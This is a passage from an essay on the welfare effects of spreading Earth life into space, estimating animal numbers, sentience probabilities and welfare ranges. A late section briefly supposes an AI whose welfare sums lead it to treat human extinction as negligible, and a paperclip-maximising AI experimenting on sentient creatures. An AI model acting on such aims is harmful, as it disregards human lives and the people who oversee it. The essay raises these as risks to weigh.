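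Estimates for wild animals are much rougher. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) compared birdwatchers' records with expert counts for 724 species, then extrapolated to the rest. Its median estimate is 50 billion birds, but its mean is 428 billion because some of the possible totals are enormous. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports estimates of almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents. Bats make up two thirds of all wild mammals, according to the Weizmann Institute, so the total is about 84 billion. Critics of that research used local population densities and got a much higher total weight. The original team replied in *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) that about 85% of the critics' total comes from ten species.

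In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) used about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites to estimate that about 10 quintillion (10<sup>19</sup>) arthropods live on land. Arthropods include insects, spiders and mites. They estimate that more than 95% of these animals are mites and springtails, which are tiny soil animals, so at most about 0.5 quintillion are true insects. Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic worms, are even more numerous. In *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther estimate that surface soils contain 440 quintillion (4.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>) of them.

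The remaining figures in the table come from Reducing Suffering's *How Many Wild Animals Are There*, where Tomasik describes his estimates as amateur.

| Animals alive at one time | Estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | over 8 billion | none given | Daily Maverick |
| Farmed land vertebrates | 24 billion | none given | Reducing Suffering |
| Farmed fish | 223 billion | 180–265 billion | Rethink Priorities |
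| Farmed shrimps | 230 billion | 150–370 billion | Rethink Priorities |
| Farmed insects (two main types) | 38 billion | 4–255 billion | Rethink Priorities |
| Wild mammals | 84 billion | 100 billion to 1 trillion in Tomasik's estimate | Weizmann Institute, Reducing Suffering |
| Wild birds | 50 billion | mean of 428 billion | Callaghan and colleagues |
| Wild fish | no single figure | 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion or more | Reducing Suffering |
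| Land arthropods | 10 quintillion | 5–20 quintillion | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Soil nematodes | 440 quintillion | 100 quintillion to 10 sextillion for all nematodes | Van den Hoogen and colleagues, Reducing Suffering |

Even the upper end for fish may be too low. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Bristlemouth dominance* (2019) explains how researchers estimate the number of bristlemouths, small glowing fish that live in deep water. They divide the number caught in a net by the volume of water it sampled, then multiply by the volume of that whole layer of the ocean. This gives quadrillions of fish for this one group. But the density they start from ranges from 1 to 12 fish per cubic metre, and that range alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of twelve.

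These uncertainties hardly affect which animal is typical. If nematodes are sentient, a randomly chosen sentient individual is nearly always a nematode. If nematodes aren't sentient but arthropods are, it is usually a mite or a springtail. If only insects and vertebrates are sentient, it is probably an insect, and if only vertebrates are, it is most likely a fish.

### Whether fish, crustaceans and insects feel anything

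The case for sentience is strongest for fish. In 2020, *From Land to Water*, a paper on fish welfare, described the key evidence as supporting fish sentience. Mood and Brooke (2024) call fish "widely recognised as sentient beings" in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*.

There is less evidence about crustaceans, and Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* notes that much of it comes from a small number of studies. In its forecasts of animal farming, Rethink Priorities says that evidence is growing for a "non-negligible chance" that shrimps and insects are sentient. Birch is similarly cautious when he calls adult insects sentience candidates.

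Researchers turn such evidence into a probability by listing traits that would be more likely in a sentient animal, checking which of them each species has, and combining the results. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives an average probability of sentience of 43% for crabs, 30% for ants, 29% for black soldier flies, 8% for silkworms and 7% for the nematode *C. elegans*. The ranges are wide, running from 8% to 57% for black soldier flies. The median for *C. elegans* is only 0.4%, but a few much higher values raise the average to 7%.

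These percentages are judgements, and nobody can check them against outcomes the way forecasters can check predictions of rain. They also depend on which traits researchers have looked for. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* found that evidence of an animal lacking a trait is rare, and that many of the least-studied traits are emotional. So a low probability for silkworms may partly reflect how little anyone has studied them.

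### How researchers estimate a welfare range

A sentient animal might still feel everything faintly. In Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, Bob Fischer tries to estimate how intensely 11 farmed species can feel. A species' welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can experience, relative to the same distance in humans. Fischer assumes hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them.

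Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so Fischer's team looked for indirect signs. They began with theories of what feelings are for. Feelings might help an animal judge how good or bad something is, compare very different options, or learn. On each theory, an animal with more complex perceptions, decisions or emotions might have a wider range of feeling. The team searched the literature for more than 90 relevant traits, such as parental care and reversal learning (the ability to stop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward).

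The team scored each trait as present or absent and ran the scores through several models, which gave a spread of possible ranges for each species. Some animals may also have more moments of experience per second than people do. The team partly adjusted for this, using the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to each species. Finally, they adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient.

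| Species | Median welfare range (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Shrimps | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0–0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

The figure for chickens compares the intensity of feelings at a single moment, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Comparing whole lives also requires multiplying by lifespan. If an animal with a range of 0.5 lives for 10 years and a human for 80, the human has 16 times the animal's lifetime capacity for welfare. The wide intervals are more informative than the medians. A shrimp may feel nothing at all, or its feelings may be slightly more intense than ours.

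### Objections to the estimates

Fischer agrees with some of the criticism. He finds it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, but knows of no non-arbitrary way to correct the scores. Scoring traits as present or absent also hides large differences, since a hen and a human parent both count as caring for their young.

Another objection is that the estimates are too high because researchers rarely show that an animal lacks a trait. Fischer thinks this could justify reducing the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. He points out that the team counted missing data against the animals, and that animals' abilities have often surprised scientists.

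Critics who reject Fischer's philosophical assumptions would give animals less weight. Fischer argues that dropping hedonism should reduce the estimates by about two thirds at most, because pleasure and pain matter a lot on most other theories too. Others want to give more weight to neuron counts, which would favour humans. Fischer doubts that these counts are a good guide, and notes that some ways of using them would raise the figures for invertebrates.

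A welfare range also doesn't show where the neutral point lies within it. Suppose human welfare could vary from 0 to 100 and a chicken's from −9 to +1. The chicken's range would be 10% of the human's, the same as if it ran from −5 to +5. But the case for creating chickens would be much weaker with the −9 to +1 range, because a chicken's worst state would be nine times as far from neutral as its best.

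I think the weakest step is the one from traits to intensity.

A species could learn quickly and have only faint feelings, and a simple animal might need stronger pain because it has fewer other ways to learn. Without an independent measure of intensity, nobody can test whether animals with more traits like quick learning have stronger feelings.

### A sum that depends on its weights

Suppose that all 8 billion people are at +1, the level of an average person in full health. This is generous, since many people are ill. Their total is +8 billion. Now give each of the 10 quintillion land arthropods a 10% chance of sentience, a welfare range of 0.001 and an average welfare of −0.01, which is 1% of the way from neutral to the worst state it can experience:

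10<sup>19</sup> × 0.1 × 0.001 × (−0.01) = −10<sup>13</sup>

The arthropod total is −10 trillion, 1,250 times the size of the human total. The three weights are invented. If only the 500 quadrillion true insects count, their total is −500 billion, still about 60 times the size of the human total. The table shows how far each weight would have to fall, with the others unchanged, for the human and arthropod totals to cancel out.

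| Weight | Starting value | Break-even for all land arthropods | Break-even for insects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sentience | 10% | 0.008% | 0.16% |
| Welfare range | 0.001 | 0.0000008 | 0.000016 |
| Average welfare | −0.01 | −0.000008 | −0.00016 |

Any one of these changes looks extreme, but smaller changes to all three weights multiply together. If each weight fell to slightly less than a tenth of its starting value, the total for people and arthropods would be positive. For insects alone, cutting each weight to slightly less than a quarter would be enough.

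The total also becomes positive if the average arthropod's welfare is +0.01 instead of −0.01. The arthropods then add 10 trillion, and the 8 billion from humans barely changes the total. So with these weights, the value of a copied Earth depends on whether a mite's life is slightly pleasant or slightly unpleasant, and nobody has measured that.

Making welfare ranges proportional to neuron counts would change the result. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a fruit fly's has about 140,000, so a fly's welfare range would be about 0.0000016 of a human's. If every insect had that range, their total would be about −0.8 billion, and humans would outweigh them. Using the square root of the ratio instead gives about 0.0013, close to the value in the original sum, and insects would outweigh humans. This is why Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model changed sign when they switched from one formula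 to the other.

Fischer's estimates can replace two of the invented weights, because they already include the chance of sentience. If every insect had the silkworm's median of 0.002, the lowest in his table, the insects' total would be −10 trillion. With the black soldier fly's 0.013, it would be −65 trillion. But the lower ends of both intervals round to 0.000, so his results are also compatible with insects having almost no weight.

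The −10 trillion in the original sum averages very different possibilities. If arthropods are either all sentient or all not, there is a 90% chance that the true total is +8 billion and a 10% chance that it is about −100 trillion. Copying Earth would then probably be good, but its expected value would be hugely negative, so someone who maximises expected value would refuse. Others may be reluctant to let a 10% chance decide, and even more reluctant in the case of nematodes, which are less likely to be sentient but more numerous. With a 7% chance of sentience and the same average welfare of −0.01, nematodes would cancel out humanity's welfare in expectation if their welfare range were just one 40-millionth of ours.

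### What farming adds

Farmed animals are far less numerous than wild insects, but people know more about how farmed animals live. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* concludes that most farmed animals are on factory farms, although good data are scarce. In the United States the share is about 99%, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. The same article says that farmers usually take calves from their mothers soon after birth, and often castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic.

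The industry is also growing faster than the human population. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) reports that farms killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, 1.85% more than the year before, while the number of people grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. About 10 billion meat chickens are alive at any time and farms kill 76 billion a year, so each lives about seven weeks on average.

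Multiplying the number of animals by their median welfare ranges shows how bad their lives would have to be to offset the human total:

- Meat chickens: 10.1 billion × 0.332 = 3.4 billion
- Fish, using the lower figure for salmon: 223 billion × 0.056 = 12.5 billion
- Shrimps: 230 billion × 0.031 = 7.1 billion

These add up to 23 billion. If the animals were, on average, about 35% of the way from neutral to their worst possible state, they would cancel out 8 billion people at +1. In an example with invented figures, Fischer puts hens in conventional cages at 50% and cage-free hens at 25%. If most farmed animals were as badly off as his caged hens, the total for people and farmed animals would be negative. But fish contribute more than half of the 23 billion, and their welfare range and living conditions are less certain than those of chickens.

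Insects could soon matter as much as shrimps do now. Rethink Priorities forecasts that by 2033 farms will hold 417 billion black soldier flies and mealworms at any time, about 11 times as many as now. The range is wide, from 112 billion to 1.7 trillion, because it is unclear whether insect farming will be profitable.

### Why the total view may favour mice

If small animals' lives are even slightly good, the total view can favour creating enormous numbers of them. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, starts with a million happy humans. Two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy, would have greater total welfare. Four million dogs, each more than half as happy as the chimpanzees, would have more still. The sequence can continue to trillions of oysters whose lives are barely worth living.

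Defenders of the total view often say the human version of the repugnant conclusion could never happen, because overcrowding might lower total welfare, the Earth couldn't support enough people, and governments would have to control how many children people had. O'Brien argues these replies don't work for animals. Small animals need few resources, farms already hold hundreds of billions of them, and people routinely control their breeding. Keepers could also prevent most early deaths by limiting births to the number of young they could feed.

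O'Brien compares species by how efficiently they turn resources into welfare, using mice as an example. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse eats 3 grams, so one person's food could feed 600 mice. O'Brien guesses from Fischer's results for pigs and chickens that a mouse's welfare range is a quarter of a human's. If the mice were as happy as people relative to that range, the 600 mice would together have 600 × 0.25 = 150 times the welfare of one person at any moment. Even if a mouse's pleasures were only a hundredth as intense as ours, the mice would together have six times the person's welfare. But each mouse, living two years at a quarter of the intensity, would have only 1/160 of the welfare of a person who lives 80 years.

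Bees may be even more efficient. *What is a welfare range* divides Fischer's estimates by the calories each species uses. A bee needs 0.0327 kilocalories a day, so a human diet of 2,000 would support about 61,000 bees, with a combined welfare range more than 4,000 times that of one person. But keeping an animal happy takes more than food, and a wide welfare range doesn't guarantee that a bee would be happy.

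The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose work O'Brien discusses, calls the insect version the "rebugnant conclusion". Sebo suggests that people might still do more good by helping humans first, because humanity may later be much better at improving animals' lives. O'Brien replies that this only postpones the conclusion. Artificial minds might be more efficient than mice, but O'Brien expects simple animal-like ones to take fewer resources to make than human-like ones.

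The main way to resist this conclusion is to give human lives more weight. John Stuart Mill thought that "higher" pleasures, such as philosophy and great music, were superior to those that people share with animals. O'Brien only needs higher pleasures to be so much better that no feasible number of mice could make up for their loss, which is a weaker claim than Mill's that no amount of lower pleasure can match them. On the figures above, higher pleasures would have to make human life more than 150 times as good as a hedonist thinks it is. That is a much larger change than Fischer allows for. If dropping hedonism cuts animals' weight by two thirds, 600 mice still have about 50 times the welfare of one person.

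Favouring humans would also have drawbacks. On the total view, we should then replace wilderness with cities and farms for plant foods, because wild animals would use land that could support more people. O'Brien finds both the mouse world and the human world unappealing, and suggests that a population's value may depend on more than its total welfare. Someone who keeps the total view has little reason to copy Earth's present mix of species, because the same resources could produce more welfare if they supported whichever species produces it most efficiently.

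## What AI-enabled expansion would reproduce

Settlers would take the organisms they needed or liked, along with some microbes they failed to remove. They are unlikely to choose species by how much happiness each produces from a given amount of food. People might also stay at home and send machines instead. A full copy of Earth is only one possible result, so the evidence about present lives is much more useful for judging some kinds of expansion than others.

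| What spreads | What it copies from Earth | Which present evidence applies |
|---|---|---|
| Planets made habitable (terraforming) | People, wild ecosystems and perhaps farms | Most of it, adjusted for new conditions |
| Planets seeded with microbes (directed panspermia) | Simple life and natural selection | Evolutionary theory |
| Enclosed settlements with farms | People and farmed animals | Human surveys and research on farms |
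| Enclosed settlements without farms | People, perhaps with parks | Human surveys |
| Simulated ecosystems | Whatever the programmers imitate | Field studies, if the imitation is faithful and can feel |
| Digital minds designed from scratch | Possibly nothing | Almost none |
| Machinery that feels nothing | Industry | None, since it has no welfare |

### Planets with ecosystems

Terraforming means changing a planet's air, chemistry and temperature until life from Earth can survive there. Tomasik (2014) describes the usual plan, which starts with hardy microbes, continues with plants and perhaps ends with animals. The early stages would be useful in themselves, since a thicker atmosphere on Mars would block some cosmic rays, make flight easier and reduce the need for pressure suits. So people could start terraforming before deciding whether to bring animals.

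Early research on making Mars habitable has begun. Choi (2026), in *Scientists engineer microbe to help humanity settle Mars*, reports on a nonprofit startup whose engineered microbe might one day help settlers. David (2026), in *Could we actually terraform Mars?*, describes a research plan to find out whether people could warm the planet enough for Earth life. But Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated the mass, heat, oxygen and energy needed to fully terraform Mars and concluded that the project is far beyond humanity's present abilities (TechNews, *火星想要徹底地球化，工程規模遠超人類現有文明程度*, 2026).

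Perhaps 300 million planets in our galaxy could be habitable. People would terraform a large share of them only if they had both enormous power and a strong preference for living on planets. That might happen if whoever controlled a very capable AI wanted a future of biological humans and real nature. It might also happen if nobody ever built such an AI and people spread slowly over millions of years. Neither seems very likely, but the terraformed planets would hold so many animals that even a small chance matters.

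O'Brien (2024) estimates the harm of spreading wildlife to one planet. He assumes that ten trillion wild animals die each year and that each has one minute of net suffering. That comes to about 19 million years of suffering every year (O'Brien's figure is 18.2 million), or 19 quadrillion years if the wildlife survives for a billion years. Reducing the chance of spreading wildlife to one planet by 0.1% would then prevent 19 trillion years of suffering in expectation. By O'Brien's figures, that is more than a thousand times the suffering people cause each year by using animals for food.

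O'Brien calls these assumptions extremely conservative. They are conservative about how many animals die and how long each suffers, but not about whether suffering outweighs pleasure, which is the point in dispute. If the average animal instead had one net minute of pleasure, the same calculation would imply that terraforming is enormously good.

The survivorship figures and field studies apply more directly to terraforming than to any other way of spreading wildlife, but they describe animals in the places where they evolved. By St Jules's argument, the first generations on a new planet would probably fare worse. Settlers would also choose which species to bring. They could have breathable air and crops without lions or cod, but soil from Earth would probably carry mites and nematodes. So even on a planet with no wild vertebrates, welfare could depend on whether mites feel anything.

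### Life sent out to evolve

Directed panspermia means sending microbes to lifeless planets and leaving them to evolve. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed it in 1973 as a possible origin of life on Earth. They pointed out that a rocket moving at only 0.1% of the speed of light could cross 100,000 light years in 100 million years, which is short compared with the age of the galaxy.

*The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes a faster method. Lasers on or near Earth would push a tiny probe by its sail, and a magnetic or electric sail would slow it down at its destination. Sivula assumes that humanity could do this within the century. Such a probe needs no crew or life support, so seeding could become possible well before terraforming. One rich and determined group could also do it against most people's wishes.

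Sivula first makes the best case for sending life to other stars. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some small red stars can shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in the galaxy, giving it that much more time would be extraordinarily good. Waiting is also risky, because a catastrophe might destroy civilisation before anyone sends a probe. To support the idea that life has value apart from its use to people, Sivula imagines the last person on Earth, who knows that every living thing will die painlessly after her. With some effort, she could save a little of that life. Most people think she should, although no human would ever benefit.

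Sivula adds that someone who is unsure about all this still has a reason to seed planets, because creating life is not bad on any reasonable view, other things being equal. But other things may not be equal if the microbes' descendants can suffer. Because of this objection, Sivula concludes that humanity should wait until researchers know more.

The chemist Michael Mautner goes further and proposes maximising the total amount of life, measured in kilograms multiplied by years. On that measure, ten tonnes of bacteria living for one year are worth as much as one tonne of elephants living for ten years. Mautner also says that the quality of life matters and that we may prefer conscious life. He argues that organisms reveal the purpose of life by striving to survive and reproduce. Tomasik replies that Mautner confuses what living things tend to do with what people have reason to want.

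Microbes presumably feel nothing, so the effect on welfare depends on whether sentient animals eventually evolve. On Earth that took about 3.5 billion years. It might never happen on another planet, but if it took as long on one that stayed habitable for six billion years, sentient animals could live there for 2.5 billion years.

We couldn't learn from surveys or life tables how such animals would fare. Natural selection is the only thing they would certainly share with us. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a 2025 draft paper, argues that selection would probably produce suffering again because punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward. It adds that missing a reward can hurt, whereas avoiding a punishment isn't usually enjoyable. This second claim is doubtful, since relief can be a great pleasure. Such evolutionary arguments can give us reason to expect suffering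 without showing that it outweighs enjoyment, as the correction to Ng's proof showed.

O'Brien's earlier paper, *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that we have strong reasons to expect a seeding mission to do more harm than good. Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, weigh the value of making life more abundant against the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Koberlein, in *be fruitful and multipy*, reports that they oppose seeding for now. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, adds that we can't wait too long. But Earth has at least a billion habitable years left, so the main reason to hurry is the chance that civilisation ends first.

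Life could also spread by accident, because engineers can't completely sterilise spacecraft and astronauts carry millions of microbes. This is unlikely to produce anything sentient within our solar system. Mars may become milder in about a billion years, but much of it could still be as harsh as the driest valleys in Antarctica.

### Enclosed settlements

People could also live in large rotating stations, or under domes. Planets use material inefficiently, since nearly all of their rock only provides gravity and blocks radiation. Stations are hollow, so the material in Ceres, the largest asteroid, could be enough to build stations with more than a hundred times Earth's land area. This is a good reason to expect that settlers with a choice would build habitats instead of remaking planets.

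The risk to animals also depends on where people settle. Mal Graham of Wild Animal Initiative reports in *Transformative AI and wild animals* (2025) that the organisation's science director worries much more about settling Mars than Venus. Settlers on Mars would probably live on the ground. The only mild part of Venus is high in its atmosphere, so people there would live in something like a space station and would be less likely to bring animals.

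Whether a settlement is good for its inhabitants could depend mostly on whether it has animal farms. Earth now has about 58 farmed chickens, fish and shrimps for each person, so a station of 10,000 people with the same diet would hold about 580,000 of these animals. If those animals' lives were bad enough, they would cancel out the good in the settlers' lives. Without farms, the answer would depend only on the settlers' welfare.

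Growing animal feed in a closed habitat is inefficient, so plants or cultured meat would probably cost less. But Browning and Veit (*Longtermism and Animals*, 2025) think new settlements might keep animals as an easy source of protein. O'Brien notes that scientists have already proposed systems for farming animals off Earth. He adds that people might pay extra for "authentic" meat, or breed animals for medical research and organ transplants.

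O'Brien thinks it matters whether people stop farming animals before they settle other worlds. If they do, the settlers will take no herds with them, and to start farming them again, each colony would have to acquire both the animals and the habit. If animal farming is still normal when the settlers leave, some colonies may keep it long after Earth gives it up, and take it to new colonies they found.

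A station might also have parks with deer or songbirds. Keepers would have to feed them, control their numbers and treat their diseases, so the animals might live more as they would in a zoo than in the wild. Keepers could then prevent most early deaths, though they might not try.

The human surveys are the best available evidence about the settlers themselves. They suggest that most people would feel good more often than bad in decent conditions. But everyone surveyed lives on Earth, and few of them depend on a machine to breathe, so the findings may not apply to settlers.

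### Simulated nature and designed minds

Tomasik expects most minds that originate from Earth to be digital in the long run. Some might be animals. People could recreate ancient landscapes for pleasure, and biologists could simulate evolution to study it. Even a game set indoors might include a fly caught in a spider's web. If these animals had realistic digital brains, they might suffer when something ate them.

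Simulated animals would need much more than a realistic appearance to be sentient. A visitor to a virtual forest wants to see a deer run away, and a programmer can produce that without imitating the deer's nervous system. Detailed brains would also use a lot of computing power, so programmers would have a strong incentive to leave them out. Scientific simulations are more worrying, because someone studying how fear evolved might need to simulate brains in detail.

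A perfect simulation of a cod population would have the same life table as the real one. But the programmer could give each cod two young instead of two million, or limit its pain. We can learn from field studies how the cod in a faithful copy would fare, but not whether anyone would want to make such a copy.

Digital minds needn't resemble animals. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles, so a digital mind might have far more experience in a day than a biological one. Small minds might also take fewer resources to run. O'Brien points out that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and a mouse's has 70 million. If the resources a digital mind needs are proportional to its number of neurons, one human mind needs as much as about 1,200 mouse minds. Someone trying to produce as much pleasure as possible might therefore make digital mice, for the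 same reason that the total view may favour real ones.

If digital minds can feel anything, how they feel would depend on their design, and a designer would not need to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure that Shulman attributes to evolution. It should be possible in principle to make a mind whose worst moments are mildly pleasant, or one whose best moments are terrible.

Few people would want to do that. The greater danger may be that suffering turns out to be useful. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that learn through a process resembling pain. If they worked well, companies or governments might run them in huge numbers. But a program that avoids whatever lowers its score may feel nothing. The data on hormones, survival and daily moods can't settle whether it feels anything, because they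 all come from living bodies.

### Machinery that feels nothing

Factories and robots that feel nothing would add nothing to total welfare, however far they spread. Filling a galaxy with them would be far worse than filling it with copies of Earth if the average life on Earth is good, but better if that life is bad.

Tomasik doubts that machines would stay so simple. He considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of an AI with a pointless aim. It would still need to do science, design robots and plan for rivals. It might run experiments on sentient creatures, and its own workers might be sentient too.

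Taking these possibilities together, Tomasik gives a 70% chance that spreading into space would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate is only about suffering, so it is compatible with a future that contains a thousand times more happiness than suffering. 70% is therefore surprisingly low, since almost any large population of sentient beings will include some who suffer.

The other 30% partly reflects what might happen without us. Humans might prevent suffering by helping wild animals on other planets, or by reaching those planets before a crueller civilisation does. Tomasik illustrates the second possibility with invented numbers. Suppose that aliens who colonised our part of the universe would cause 1 unit of suffering, and humans who kept control of their own expansion would cause 0.5. If there is a 50% chance that humans lose control and the result is as bad as the alien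 one, the expected suffering from human expansion is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

So expanding would be better than staying home only if the chance of aliens arriving later were above 75%. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident when nobody has found any aliens.

### What AI changes

Estimates of how long terraforming would take range from 50 years to 100 million years. An AI that could design organisms and run factories on Mars might make the shorter estimates more realistic. It would also make seeding probes cheaper.

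AI could also help people find out how animals feel, but perhaps not soon enough. Graham expects it to speed up modelling and monitoring first. Software can already recognise behaviour in many hours of video, and future recorders might pick up a single animal's heartbeat. But someone still has to catch animals, take blood and test whether a proposed sign of distress occurs with distress, and that work will speed up much less without capable robots. Engineers might therefore be able to build an ecosystem, and predict the population of every species in it, before anyone knows whether its animals have good lives. Graham suggests researchers concentrate now on the experiments AI is least likely to take over.

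With better knowledge, people might redesign the animals. Browning and Veit suggest breeding or engineering them to take more pleasure in their ordinary surroundings. They also discuss gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. O'Brien thinks the main problem is that many species have far more young than can survive, so large improvements would probably require genetic changes. He expects the necessary technology to take decades. Smaller broods would address the problem directly, but would also affect every predator that eats the young. A new planet would at least let designers start with a few species and add others slowly.

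*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* warns against assuming that people will reduce the animals' suffering. They would have to want to, agree on how to do it and succeed, and there is little evidence that they would do all three.

Much depends on whose values guide the AI. In March 2026 Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the same organisation as Graham, estimated a 30% chance that advanced AI would go well for animals if it went well for humans. The estimate is this low mainly because an AI that faithfully followed the average person's current values would tolerate factory farms and ignore wild animals. If those values became permanent, people would never have the chance to grow more concerned about animals. A review that Eckerström Liedholm cites found that only two of about 70 AI ethics guidelines mentioned animal welfare, though the AI company Anthropic has since added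 a reference to it in the document that guides its models.

Eckerström Liedholm counts AI as going well for humans if they are at least as well off as they are now, but as going well for animals only if their experiences become noticeably better and are good on balance. A world in which nothing changed would therefore count as going well for humans but not for animals. So the estimate doesn't mean that AI has a 70% chance of making animals worse off.

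Giving an AI a strong commitment to animals is also risky. An AI that added up the welfare of every copepod, a tiny crustacean, might treat human extinction as negligible. This worry isn't far-fetched, since in the sum for land arthropods, the human total was less than a thousandth of the arthropod total. Eckerström Liedholm would prefer AI companies to include animal welfare as one concern among several.

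### The logger argument

If animal suffering would make it wrong to create wild ecosystems on other planets, it may seem that we should also destroy the ones on Earth. Most people find that idea appalling, so they may conclude that animal suffering can't make it wrong to create ecosystems. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the logger argument, after a phrase the philosophers Tyler John and Jeff Sebo use for the idea that we should destroy habitats for the animals' own good.

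In the draft's analogy, it is wrong to have a child while planning to abandon it, but it doesn't follow that we should kill orphans. Once someone exists, they usually want to stay alive, and killing them is wrong for reasons that don't apply to not creating them. John and Sebo add that exterminating animals would probably make people more callous.

This is a good reply to the argument, but another version is harder to answer. People could in principle end most wildlife without killing anything, by giving animals contraceptives. If the only thing wrong with an ecosystem on Mars is that its future animals would have bad lives, the same objection seems to apply to animals not yet born on Earth. On the total view, preventing a bad life is equally good on either planet.

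One possible answer is that people and other animals depend on Earth's ecosystems, so destroying those ecosystems would do harm that leaving Mars empty wouldn't. Another is that nobody knows whether wild lives are bad on balance. Destroying an ecosystem and creating one would both be hard to undo, so someone who wants to keep their options open can reasonably refuse to do either. Ng has a further reason to protect nature on Earth, since he hopes that people will learn to improve animals' lives.

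Some people at least partly accept the supposedly absurd conclusion of the logger argument. Tomasik, for example, already thinks that losing wild habitat is usually good, so the argument has no force against him.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* acknowledges that its reasoning against creating new ecosystems also counts against filling Earth's deserts, polar regions or lifeless parts of the sea with wildlife. Many environmentalists would find this hard to accept, although leaving these places as they are is much less drastic than destroying a rainforest.

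### Including animals in long-term thinking

Longtermists believe that improving the far future is one of the main moral priorities of our time, because so many lives could lie ahead. Browning and Veit argue that longtermists have mostly forgotten animals. The low estimate of the number of future people, 10<sup>15</sup>, is only about the number of vertebrates in the oceans today.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has given two reasons for leaving animals out of such calculations: it is unclear whether our actions will help or harm them, and including them would probably change the results by a factor of no more than 10 to 100. Browning and Veit reject both reasons. By their figures, there are about 100,000 vertebrates for each human. If each counted a thousandth as much as a person, together they would count 100 times as much as humanity. That is within Tarsney's range, but if the animals'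 lives are bad, including them can turn a good total into a terrible one.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead thinks that helping people does more for the long run than helping animals, because people who are helped go on to help others, while a chicken given painkillers does nothing for future chickens. O'Brien agrees about the painkillers but replies that ending factory farming would help all the animals that would otherwise have been born on farms later, possibly on several planets.

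O’Brien also thinks that more is at stake for animals than for people. Longtermists worry most about human futures in which people die out or never reach their potential, but an empty world contains no suffering. He thinks that in the most likely futures for animals, huge numbers go on suffering as they do now. Sentient animals have survived for half a billion years and several mass extinctions, so their situation is unlikely to change unless people change it.

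This last argument assumes, as O'Brien does, that most wild lives are bad. Browning and Veit doubt that suffering outweighs enjoyment in the wild, yet they recommend many of the same things he does, including research on animal welfare and wider moral concern for animals. Where possible, they would rather improve lives than prevent them. If an animal's life would be worth −5, preventing it gains 5, while turning it into a life worth +5 gains 10. O'Brien also hopes to improve wild lives, but he puts more emphasis on stopping wildlife from spreading before anyone knows how to make those lives better.

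### How much of a large future would resemble Earth

Tomasik thinks that digital minds may make terraforming irrelevant. Terraforming would take thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most, an estimate that now looks very cautious. Digital minds wouldn't need air or soil. They could also use far more energy than life on a planet, since Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If terraforming became much faster, it might happen first, but planets would still be an inefficient use of energy and rock.

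People don't always want what is efficient, though. We evolved to like other humans and living landscapes, and a very rich civilisation could afford both. In *Greening the universe*, Owe makes an environmental case for expanding into space, based on the value of Earth's ecosphere as a whole. The physicist Claudius Gros, who proposes seeding planets with microbes, thinks life is beautiful and deserves a chance to flourish. According to O'Brien, the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested moving species to other planets before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

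*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* objects that it is presumptuous to create animals for the sake of meaning or beauty unrelated to how their lives feel to them. Someone who values ecosystems for their own sake could reply that welfare isn't the only thing that matters, but they would still have to explain how much suffering the beauty could justify.

How many animals an expansion would involve depends partly on why people want nature there. People who like walking in the woods might be content with a park on a space station, or with a virtual forest in which nothing feels pain. But those who value wildness for its own sake would want an ecosystem that runs without keepers, and in such ecosystems most young animals die soon after birth.

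Earth-like ecosystems therefore seem likely to be a small part of any very large future, but less likely to be absent altogether. If people terraformed one in a thousand of the galaxy's habitable planets, there would be 300,000 new Earths. A classical utilitarian might still care much more about the digital minds, if there were enough of them. Someone who thinks happiness can't offset extreme suffering would care about all 300,000 planets, however happy everyone else was. And if digital minds can't feel anything, most of the sentient beings in such a future would be wild animals.

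## How likely expansion is to be good, and how uncertain the estimates are

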